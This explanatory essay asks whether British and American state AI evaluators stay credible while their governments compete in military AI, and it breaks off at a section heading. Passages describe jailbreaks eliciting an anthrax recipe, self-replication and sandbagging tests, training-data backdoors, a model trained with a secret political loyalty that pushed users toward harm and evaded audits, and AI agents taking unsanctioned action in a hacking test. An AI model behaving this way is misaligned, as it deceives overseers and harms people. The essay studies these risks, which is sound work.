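# Can a state be a credible neutral AI evaluator while competing in military AI?

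## What state AI evaluators do and why military AI complicates their role

A state AI evaluator is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISSI. AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has used its current name since 2026.

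Both evaluators concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Where they can, they test a model before its developer releases it, which is called pre-deployment testing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares AISI's work to crash-testing a car or trialling a new drug. But armed forces want some of the abilities that make an AI model dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computers, whereas a government has no use for a dangerous car. Britain and the United States both fund military AI (AI for armed forces or for offensive intelligence work) and compete with other states over it, so outsiders have reason to ask how far they can trust either government's test reports.

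### How the two institutes began

In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak moved the discussion from economic opportunity to risk and got each of them to agree to let a new task force of British officials test their latest models before release. No other country had such a deal. That November, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government made the task force a permanent institute.

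The American government announced its own institute on the summit's first day. In the founding notice, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce promised that the institute would work with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations". The American institute did not sign agreements for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models until August 2024, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025).

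AI companies knew their own models far better than governments did, but Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, pointed out that the only people testing these models were the people building them, who were also racing each other. He said that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that only states have the legitimacy to keep their people safe. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) explained that national security tests require "access to very sensitive knowledge". For example, an evaluator who didn't know what a workable weapon design looks like would struggle to judge whether a model had produced one.

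The homework argument and the secrecy argument are in tension. If the problem with company testing is that companies gain from good results, the evaluator should have no stake in the outcome. But if the evaluator must know state secrets, it has to work closely with the people who keep them, and the department promised that the institute would draw on "the defence and national security community". The founding case for AISI therefore addressed a commercial conflict of interest in a way that made a military one more likely.

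### One test from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. Details will have changed since, but the order of events is clear enough.

Before a model arrives, staff decide whether to test it. They choose models that they expect to match or beat the best existing ones, based roughly on how much computing power went into training them. They then write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and have senior researchers and outside advisers review them. They prepare early because the developer may be close to launch by the time testing can start. AISI calls this preregistration, and it also leaves less room to change the method once the results are in.

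Developers give evaluators access voluntarily. In 2023 British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. TIME reports that the companies refused because giving weights to one government would invite requests from others, democratic or not. The officials settled for testing the models on the companies' own computers, but a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests, and AISI agreed to type in nothing classified. AISI also asks for a "helpful only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so that testers can measure capabilities that refusals would hide.

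Testing then proceeds in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something surprising, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand and devising new attacks. A big jump in ability can lead to several weeks of work by outside specialists, sometimes including studies that compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

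What the testers actually do depends on the danger:

- In hacking tests, staff connect the model to software tools and set it to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Longer exercises simulate a whole break-in. One of them, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take a skilled human about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).
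- In biology, testers often use a harmless stand-in. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a safe virus could do the same for a dangerous one. They also attack the safeguards directly. The Star describes four experts bombarding a chatbot with thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax.
- Tests for loss of control look for abilities that a model would need in order to escape human supervision, such as copying itself or deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. AI Security Institute figures put success on its self-replication tasks at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025.

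Developers receive the findings before release, so they can act on them. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before the model's 2025 launch. Others in government also receive findings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists "national security partners" among the recipients, along with companies and international counterparts. AISI's directors also write to the prime minister, as in November's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

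Evaluators report their results to the public last, and sometimes not at all. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published their joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, and compared the model with earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models. The new model did better across the board, Brookings notes, but publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) defeated its safeguards. By contrast, a pre-release test of Google's Gemini Ultra went unreported until people who knew about it told TIME.

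AISI cannot block a release, whatever it finds. Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, insisted in *Our First Year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Its findings can therefore change what happens only if somebody believes them.

### What a military interest adds

Suppose a new AI model turns out to be extremely good at breaking into computers. Different parts of the same government may want different things from it. Officials who protect hospitals and banks want the model tested and the danger known. An intelligence agency may want to buy it for the same ability that alarms those officials. Security officials want to keep it away from rival states, and diplomats want foreign governments to admire the country's AI industry and its careful testing.

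A state's military interests would bias a test report in different directions. An agency that plans to use the model has a reason not to publish the model's most useful capabilities. Someone arguing for export restrictions benefits if the model scores as dangerous, while someone selling it to an ally benefits if it scores as safe. This makes a state's possible bias harder to correct for than a company's. Readers can guess that any error in a developer's safety claims overstates safety, and discount the claims accordingly, but they can't be sure which way to adjust the findings of a state with a military stake.

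The problem can arise even when testers are honest. Evaluators have to decide which model to test first, how many days to spend trying to elicit its abilities, and which findings are too sensitive to publish. Reasonable people in a security-minded government could lean the same way on all of these decisions without noticing.

State evaluators do have ties that might produce such a lean. The Star reports that AISI recruits partly from British intelligence agencies, and that its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 directed the US institute to work on classified evaluations with the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts and decrypts communications and also protects government systems. These ties don't show that anyone has altered a result,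 and they also provide the specialist knowledge that Sunak gave as a reason for having a state evaluator.

### Neutrality, independence and credibility

People who argue about whether to trust a state evaluator often run three properties together.

Neutrality means applying the same tests and standards whichever state or company benefits from the result. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) at hacking. A result that favors American companies can still be neutral, provided the testers gave the Chinese model the same tasks and computing budget and tried equally hard to draw out its abilities. AISI's own research found that raising the cap on computing power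 changes the ability that a test measures.

An evaluator is independent if those with a stake in the result do not direct it. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining, to avoid profiting from a company whose models his staff would test. The sale was expensive, given that Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. It removed Hogarth's private stake but did not affect the stake of the government that runs AISI. AI Safety Institute (2024) staff described their organisation as "an independent evaluator" in a document that also placed it inside a government department, so the phrase can only have meant independence from the companies. Ilott and Leung wrote later that year that a planned law would be a critical step towards "the power and independence" AISI needed, which suggests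 that they thought it did not yet have enough of either. By late 2026 AI Security Institute staff worked in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

A report is credible to an audience to the degree that the audience has good reason to believe it, so the same finding can be more credible to one audience than to another. When AISI tells OpenAI that a certain string of prompts defeats a safeguard, OpenAI can check by entering the prompts. A newspaper reader who learns only that AISI found "vulnerabilities" has much weaker grounds for believing the same finding, because they have to rely on AISI's reputation.

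An evaluator can be independent, impartial or credible without being all three. A body under direct ministerial orders might run even-handed tests, and an independent one might be prejudiced against Chinese models. An evaluator that depends on an interested party can still be credible when its reports embarrass that party. For example, few readers would suspect a government of inventing AISI's 2026 disclosure that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

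### Four audiences

The state's own public, AI companies, allied governments and rival governments each have to decide whether to believe a state evaluator. They want different things from it, and some of what reassures one group makes another suspicious.

The public wants to know what the danger is and whether the government is dealing with it, so AISI needs to publish its work and someone needs to answer to parliament. Companies want their secrets kept. They give AISI access voluntarily, and Irving told TIME that it is hard to avoid keeping on good terms with them in "a purely voluntary regime". AISI therefore withholds many results, citing security and intellectual property. It has released dozens of its tests through Inspect, its free testing software, but keeps others confidential so that nobody can train a model to pass them. CEPA is too generous when it credits AISI with publishing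 its methods and findings openly through Inspect. AISI has a sound reason for keeping some tests confidential, but British voters still can't check much of its work.

Allies can see more of an evaluator's findings than other states can. CEPA quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, as calling its partnership with the American government "very robust" and saying it is based on Britain's membership in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing network of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An ally in that network may see the classified part of a finding, and it already trusts the people who produced it.

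The same network gives a rival state reason for doubt. China attended the Bletchley summit and joined its general declaration on AI risks, but it was not a party to the following day's testing agreement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as parties and refers to cooperation among governments with "aligned interests". Bradley can imagine Britain warning China about a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. But Chinese officials would have to ask whether the warning was meant to help them or to make them give up a useful model. Good manners and a reputation in Washington would not settle that question, so the officials would want to verify the claim without relying on Britain's word, for example by running the test themselves. Yet the details needed to run the test might also show them how to get the weapon design out of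 the model, and a company that lent its unreleased model to AISI would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials test it too.

An evaluator can therefore satisfy companies and allies through discretion and shared secrets, while giving the public only part of what it wants and a rival almost nothing. More openness would help satisfy the public and might help satisfy the rival, but it would put the access the tests depend on at some risk.

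Any state that both evaluates AI and acquires it for its armed forces faces this problem, including China, France, India and Israel. China has an AI safety institute and armed forces that want AI. If its evaluators declared an American model dangerous or a Chinese one safe, officials in Washington would question their neutrality just as Beijing might question AISI's. Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, argues that Britain is better placed than the United States to provide the government oversight that AI lacks. This is partly right, since Britain has no home-owned developer on the scale of OpenAI to protect. But Britain is also a Five Eyes member that buys military AI, so Beijing may not see it as very different from the United States.

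## How a military stake changes what a test report proves

A test report is evidence about an AI model only because a different model would probably have led to a different report. A military interest weakens that evidence when it makes the same report likely whatever the model is like. The interest can influence five decisions: what to test, what access to give testers, where to set the threshold for calling a model dangerous, how to interpret the results, and which findings to disclose. Economists have studied general versions of these problems since the early 1980s, mostly between sellers and buyers, and much of what they found also applies to governments.

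### Where an interest can enter

Someone who chooses the test can tilt the outcome and still report every result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both put the chance of guilt at 30%, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must by law report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides what to investigate. A perfect investigation would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. He gets more convictions from one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Incriminating evidence then makes guilt exactly as likely as innocence, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

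A state that wants others to accept its model as safe can do much the same. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and will accept it only if a test lowers that to 10% or less. A perfect test would pass 70% of such models. A laxer test that passes every safe model and about 26% of the dangerous ones would pass nearly 78%, and a model that passed would have a 10% chance of being dangerous.

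In this example, the foreign government at least knows how lax the test is. Kamenica and Gentzkow think that assumption is reasonable in medicine, where leading journals require researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling anyone. AISI shares its preregistration only with its reviewers, so Beijing can't use it to learn how hard the testers planned to look.

Even a determined tester can fail if its access to the model is limited. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only question the model failed. A government that would rather not find a problem could settle for the weaker access.

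The threshold matters because it turns a score into a word such as "dangerous", and outsiders may hear only the word. A small shift in the threshold can change the verdict on any model that scored near it. There is also reason to expect vague verdicts from an interested party. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk, meaning statements that don't directly help or hurt the speaker and that the listener can't check. It proves that the speaker will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better when the two sides' preferences are closer.

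Suppose a danger score runs from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely beforehand, and a government always wants foreigners to believe the score is one point lower than it is. The government can't credibly report exact scores, because it would always understate them, but it can credibly say "below 7" or "above 7". Foreigners would then guess the middle of the range, 3.5 or 8.5. At a true score of 7, the government would like them to guess 6, which is equally far from both. Above 7 it prefers the higher guess and below 7 the lower one, so it has no reason to misreport. If it wanted to shift their beliefs by 2.5 points or more, its reports would carry no information.

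This problem is smaller if readers can check the evaluator's work. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends that a test's design, scoring and difficulty be clear and ideally open to inspection.

A low score can also reflect how a test was run. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or it may have used up the tokens (small units of text) that the testers allowed it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how British, European Union and Australian evaluators ran the same hacking tests on two open models. They started with a shared limit of 2.5 million tokens, then varied the settings and examined how often the limit explained a failure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders added scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and reportedly drew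 more hacking ability out of some models than pre-deployment tests had measured. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge the risks from models' weapons knowledge, though its experiments used other subjects as stand-ins. An official who hopes for a low score may therefore be able to get one without falsifying anything, by stopping a test early and recording the failure as an inability.

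Under the right conditions, withholding results doesn't mislead people. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose box could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. So the seller's best policy is to disclose the true number.

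Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result, which holds only if buyers can detect that the seller is withholding something. He also finds that when buyers can take in only some of the evidence, the seller reports only the most favourable pieces.

A foreign government reading a British or American report is in a much worse position than Grossman's buyers. It may not know which tests took place, and it can't check the report's claims afterwards. State evaluators also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, so a gap in a report doesn't prove that the missing result was bad. A state with a military stake can therefore leave out awkward results and pass the omissions off as legitimate secrecy.

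### What doubt does to a verdict

Suppose a rival government puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. A tester with no stake examines the model. This tester reports "safe" for 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, so a "safe" report divides the odds of danger by 9. The odds fall to 3 to 63, a chance of about 4.5%.

Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a military interest controls the report, and that an interested tester says "safe" 90% of the time whatever the truth. A dangerous model would then get a "safe" report 50% of the time, the average of 10% from an honest tester and 90% from an interested one. A safe model would still get one 90% of the time. A "safe" report therefore lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of danger only from 30% to about 19%. If the rival is certain that a military interest controls the report, it learns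 nothing from the report and its estimate stays at 30%.

| Chance that interest controls the report | Risk after "safe" | Risk after "dangerous" | "Safe" multiplies odds of safety by | "Dangerous" multiplies odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 79% | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 7.9% | 78% | 5 | 8.2 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 75% | 3 | 7 |
| 50% | 19% | 68% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 1 | 1 |

The percentages in the left-hand column are a reader's estimates of the chance that military interests control the report. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and the table reduces each report to one word, while real reports contain more. But the table does show that even slight suspicion can weaken a report substantially. A 10% chance of control reduces the force of a "safe" report from 9 to 5.

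Repeating the test doesn't help much if the same people run it. If an honest tester's errors are independent, a second "safe" report cuts the risk from 4.5% to about 0.5%. But if there is a 50% chance that an interest controls the tester throughout, no number of "safe" reports from that tester will bring the risk below about 17.6%. The reader therefore needs a second tester who doesn't share that interest.

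### Reports against interest

Suspicion of the tester weakens a "dangerous" report much less than a "safe" one. With a 50% chance of control, a "dangerous" report multiplies the odds of danger by 5, while a "safe" report multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.8. An interested tester produces many "safe" reports and few "dangerous" ones, so a "dangerous" report probably came from honest work. Courts give extra weight to admissions against interest for much the same reason.

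*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this situation more generally. A head of state wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank for a report on the economy. With some probability the bank reports independently, and otherwise the leader picks the message. A leader who interferes always sends good news, so bad news can come only from the bank acting independently, and it is as strong evidence as it would be if the bank were always independent. In the AI example, if interested testers never reported "dangerous", a "dangerous" report would multiply the odds by 9 however strongly the rival suspected that the tester was interested, short of certainty.

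Lipnowski and his colleagues also found that trust can collapse suddenly. In their example, the firm starts out 50% sure that the economy is good and makes a large investment only if it is at least 75% sure. If the bank is independent two-thirds of the time, a fully revealing report can raise the firm's confidence to exactly 75%. If the bank is even slightly less independent, no report can. A state evaluator might likewise lose some independence without changing how any foreign government behaves, then lose a little more and find that its reassurances no longer work.

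In their model, a leader with a weaker bank sometimes has to commission a more revealing report to be believed at all, and the firm can end up better off than it would be with a fully credible bank. A government that knows others distrust it may therefore have reason to commission tougher tests.

In practice, two things limit how much a state's bad news proves. First, a state can admit a small fault to make a larger reassurance more believable, so readers should consider how much the admission hurts it. Second, readers need to know which result is bad news for the state. Its interests can favour either result, and they may reverse when the model is foreign. Suppose a rival sees a 25% chance that the state's interests favour a "safe" report and a 25% chance that they favour a "dangerous" one equally strongly. Neither report is then clearly against the state's interests, so neither gets extra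 credibility, and either one multiplies the odds that its finding is true by only about 2.3.

### The case for military testers

There is a good argument that a military stake often encourages accurate testing, despite the conflicts described so far. An army that is going to rely on a model in combat has more reason than almost anybody to find out what is wrong with it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry that enemies could slip poisoned text into a model's training data to create a backdoor, a flaw that stays hidden until the model meets a trigger. A coding model could insert security holes only into American software, or an autonomous weapon could ignore targets that carry a certain marking. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of widely different sizes.

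The US Defense Department has a lot to lose from such attacks. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of its AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is otherwise suspicious of government testing, agrees that military technical teams have a motive to find foreign backdoors.

Security agencies also have the specialist knowledge that Sunak gave as a reason for state testing. They know, for example, how foreign spies get into company networks. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the American intelligence agencies to attack AI companies' infrastructure in exercises to find weaknesses, and they want developers and security agencies to share information about threats. An evaluator cut off from this knowledge might stay independent of the security agencies but miss the attack that a professional would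 try first.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a federal benchmarking hub led by two Pentagon offices. This would put a major buyer of AI in charge of measuring what it buys, which could be an advantage or a problem depending on what the hub measures.

The argument works well for faults that would hurt the state itself. If a backdoor could turn a weapon against its owner, the owner wants to find it, probably at least as much as any civilian evaluator does. But the owner may not want to publish it. An army that finds a backdoor in its own targeting software would be foolish to announce it before fixing it. The state may therefore test very well without its public reports becoming any more informative.

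When a state wants to use an ability, its military stake improves its testing but makes its report less trustworthy. An intelligence agency that plans to break into foreign computers with a model needs to know exactly how good the model is at hacking, so it will probably test that carefully. But it also has reason to keep rivals uncertain about the result, and to prefer that the developer not train the ability away. For dangers that fall mainly on other people, such as fraud against pensioners, the stake gives an army little reason to test at all.

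Whether military expertise is worth the suspicion it brings depends on how much the reader trusts the tester. Suppose a military specialist reporting without interference is right 99% of the time, and a civilian with no stake is right 80% of the time. As before, the starting risk is 30%, and an interested tester would say "safe" 90% of the time. A rival who sees a 50% chance that the specialist's report is driven by interest should put the risk at about 17% after the specialist says "safe", compared with just under 10% after the civilian does. An ally who sees only a 5% chance of this should put the risk at about 2% after the specialist says "safe", and would be right to prefer the specialist's report.

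Even the rival should give the specialist's warnings more weight than the civilian's. A "dangerous" report multiplies the odds of danger by about 10 if it comes from the specialist, and by 4 if it comes from the civilian. Military testers are therefore more useful to a suspicious audience when they raise an alarm than when they offer reassurance.

### Hidden loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests while appearing to work normally. A military customer would want to know if its model secretly served an AI company or a foreign power. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the US executive branch has no such incentive to look for models that secretly serve it.

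The foundation argues that the executive also has the means to get such a model. AI companies depend on the executive for contracts, chip export decisions and the security approvals that let agencies buy their products. No official would have to order anything, because companies in that position learn to anticipate what the government likes. The access officials need to check a model also gives them a chance to influence how it behaves.

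The foundation's argument is about incentives, and it offers no case of a government planting a loyalty. The foundation also goes too far in describing the executive's evaluations as classified, since the American institute published its joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AISI. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) makes the incentive problem look more serious. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open model, to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to take harmful action. It did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour, and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians.

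Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty with several methods that used only the models' outputs. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model served detected it 0% of the time with a fixed set of prompts, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew the politician, the highest detection rate for any method on the three main models was 17%. An auditor who never suspects the right politician will very probably find nothing, and can honestly say so in a report.

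So it matters a great deal who decides which threats to test for. Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as the main threats, but don't list a country's own leaders separately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to use AI to seize power. A Pentagon team working from Banerjee and Aarne's list could do its job very well and still never test an AI system for loyalty to the president or the defence secretary.

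The experiment has limits. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, which is small beside a frontier model, and a broader loyalty might show in a model's behaviour more often. Lamerton and Roger also found a method that doesn't depend on naming a suspect. They asked another AI model to rate how worrying samples of the training conversations were. It picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. A state evaluator could use this method only if the developer handed over its training data, and in 2023 the companies refused to give British officials even the weights.

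## Who directs the evaluator and who gives it access to models

The American evaluator lost two directors between April and July 2026, and in November it still had only an acting director. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much money but relies on American companies for access to their models. In September 2026, the White House asked two of those companies to hold back new models. In both countries, people outside the evaluator could affect its findings before any testing began.

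### A small American office without a permanent head

President Trump's administration has renamed the American office twice, and the first change removed the word "Safety". Press reports still called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in July 2026, but by November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Foreign officials deciding whether to trust the office may well notice that its name now puts innovation before standards, although the new order doesn't change any test.

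In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, to run the office, and fired him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the American coverage, cites Washington Post sources who said that officials pushed Burns out because of his time at Anthropic. The administration was fighting with the company at the time. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. Fall resigned in July, leaving federal AI oversight without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director while keeping his NIST post (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

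There is a reasonable case against letting a company's former employee lead the testing of its models. Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares for a similar reason. But the administration presumably knew where Burns had worked when it hired him, and the Post's sources described a quarrel with the company, not a rule about conflicts of interest. If they were right, the decision about who would lead the testing was political. Later directors would know that they could lose the job over the wrong association, and Anthropic would have reason to question how fairly the office would treat its models. Nobody has shown that the dismissal changed a test result.

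CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the AP puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. That would make AISI's budget roughly $80 million. AISI uses some of its money to bring in outside specialists for weeks at a time. With less money, CAISI probably has to borrow more of its expertise, and the obvious sources for hacking and weapons are the intelligence and defence agencies. A small budget can therefore lead to military influence even if nobody intends it. By August, OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support.

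### Reporting to the White House

In November two former officials told the AP that someone had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there.

Critics told the AP that this could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others thought being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more funding.

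The more hopeful reading has some support, because CAISSI had very little standing to lose. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The participants included the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, but CNBC noted that CAISSI, the government's own AI evaluator, was not listed. Even a fully independent evaluator can have no effect if nobody consults it.

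If the new arrangement were mainly a promotion, though, one would expect it to bring more money, a permanent director and public reports. CAISSI had none of these when the AP's story appeared. It had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. This evidence favours the critics, but it is weak because the arrangement was still new.

The informality is also a problem because it makes White House influence harder to trace. Congress could ask to see a written order telling CAISSI what to test, but a phone call leaves much less of a record. An aide could suggest a delay, softer wording or a different model to start with, and staff could comply without anyone recording that a result had changed. The AP calls CAISSI "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but that description means little if its staff informally answer to the president's aides.

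Some of CAISSI's findings would remain believable. In the central bank example from Lipnowski and his colleagues, bad news stayed credible because a leader who interferes never sends any. By the same reasoning, a CAISSI report that embarrassed the White House would still be credible, while a reassuring one about an American model would be less credible than before. This reasoning would not extend to a damning report on a Chinese model, which the White House might welcome.

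### The intelligence chief's task force

The critics in the AP's story worry about the technology industry. American intelligence agencies have a separate way to exert influence, through an AI task force that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its leader is the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies, including the NSA.

In September, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration did not say how it would monitor them. On 9 October the task force went further, saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

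Putting an intelligence chief in charge is practical because an incident may involve foreign hackers or classified systems, and intelligence agencies already have secure ways of handling both. But if a model gets out of a test and breaks into a company's network, a full report explains how it got in, and that information can be used to break into other networks as well as to protect them. A civilian safety agency would want to close the security hole and warn everyone who runs the same software. An intelligence agency might want that too, or it might want to keep the hole open for its own use. Outsiders can't tell which aim will prevail when one official oversees agencies that have both.

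The White House statement that announced the task force to the AP also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI". That is an ordinary aim for a government, but an evaluator that shared it would have a reason to treat American and foreign models differently. CAISSI, a civilian office with $10 million and a part-time head, has to work alongside a task force that has much stronger political backing and is led by an intelligence chief, though this doesn't mean the task force directs CAISSI's tests.

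### AISI's place in the British government

AISI has moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office. In September the Cabinet Office announced a senior AISI appointment and answered the press when an AI company withheld a model from AISI. The web page with the November letter from AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, still described AISI as part of the science department, but the website is probably out of date.

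AISI is a research organisation within a department and has no statute of its own, so ministers can rename or move it without passing a law, and they have already done both. It is also close to ministers. Burnham has given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association report.

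Jade Leung's career shows how closely testing and policy overlap. Until the end of September 2026 she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a different body from the 2023 task force that became AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that as the prime minister's adviser she supported work on "the public sector, national security and economic growth". Narayan credited her with securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones in Britain. She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research institute.

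A prime minister benefits from an adviser who understands the tests, and Leung's double role may be one reason Downing Street has listened to AISI. But a suspicious foreign reader would see someone who helped to run the testing of AI models while also helping to promote the industry and negotiating with a country at war. Nobody has accused Leung of distorting a result, but an outsider would find it hard to rule out, because the same person was involved both in finding out what a model can do and in deciding what Britain should do with it.

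Parliament has had a harder time getting AISI's attention. On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to complain that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. By contrast, when AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister in November, he quoted their letter in remarks to MPs within about a day.

### The defence laboratory and the change of name

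When the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name in February 2025, it announced that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It also said that AISI would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British networks. The centre is part of GCHQ, which, like the NSA, both defends communications and intercepts them.

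The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected the same month. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* said the Dstl partnership showed the government turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. The institute pointed out that major AI companies had just announced plans to put their models to such uses, and warned that these systems have security weaknesses that could themselves threaten national security.

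Critics of the new name feared that AISI would concentrate on criminals and hostile states and neglect the dangers of AI itself. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, responded in a letter to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this possibility.

Kyle has turned out to be right on that point. The AI Security Institute's listed research areas include hacking, alignment (whether models behave as intended), control of models that don't, and models' ability to copy themselves. It also studies how AI might manipulate people and how society could become more resilient. An institute that had become an arm of the defence ministry would be unlikely to study all of this.

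But Kyle's answer doesn't deal with AI Now's point about Dstl. A defence laboratory might help AISI recognise a dangerous result, or it might use what AISI learns to choose and improve models for the armed forces. The same test of a model's hacking skill could serve both purposes. AI Now was therefore right to see a conflict, though its evidence was a partnership and some suggestive timing, and it gave no example of Dstl steering a test. A published agreement on which results Dstl may see and how it may use them would settle more than either side's statement did.

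### An embarrassing test

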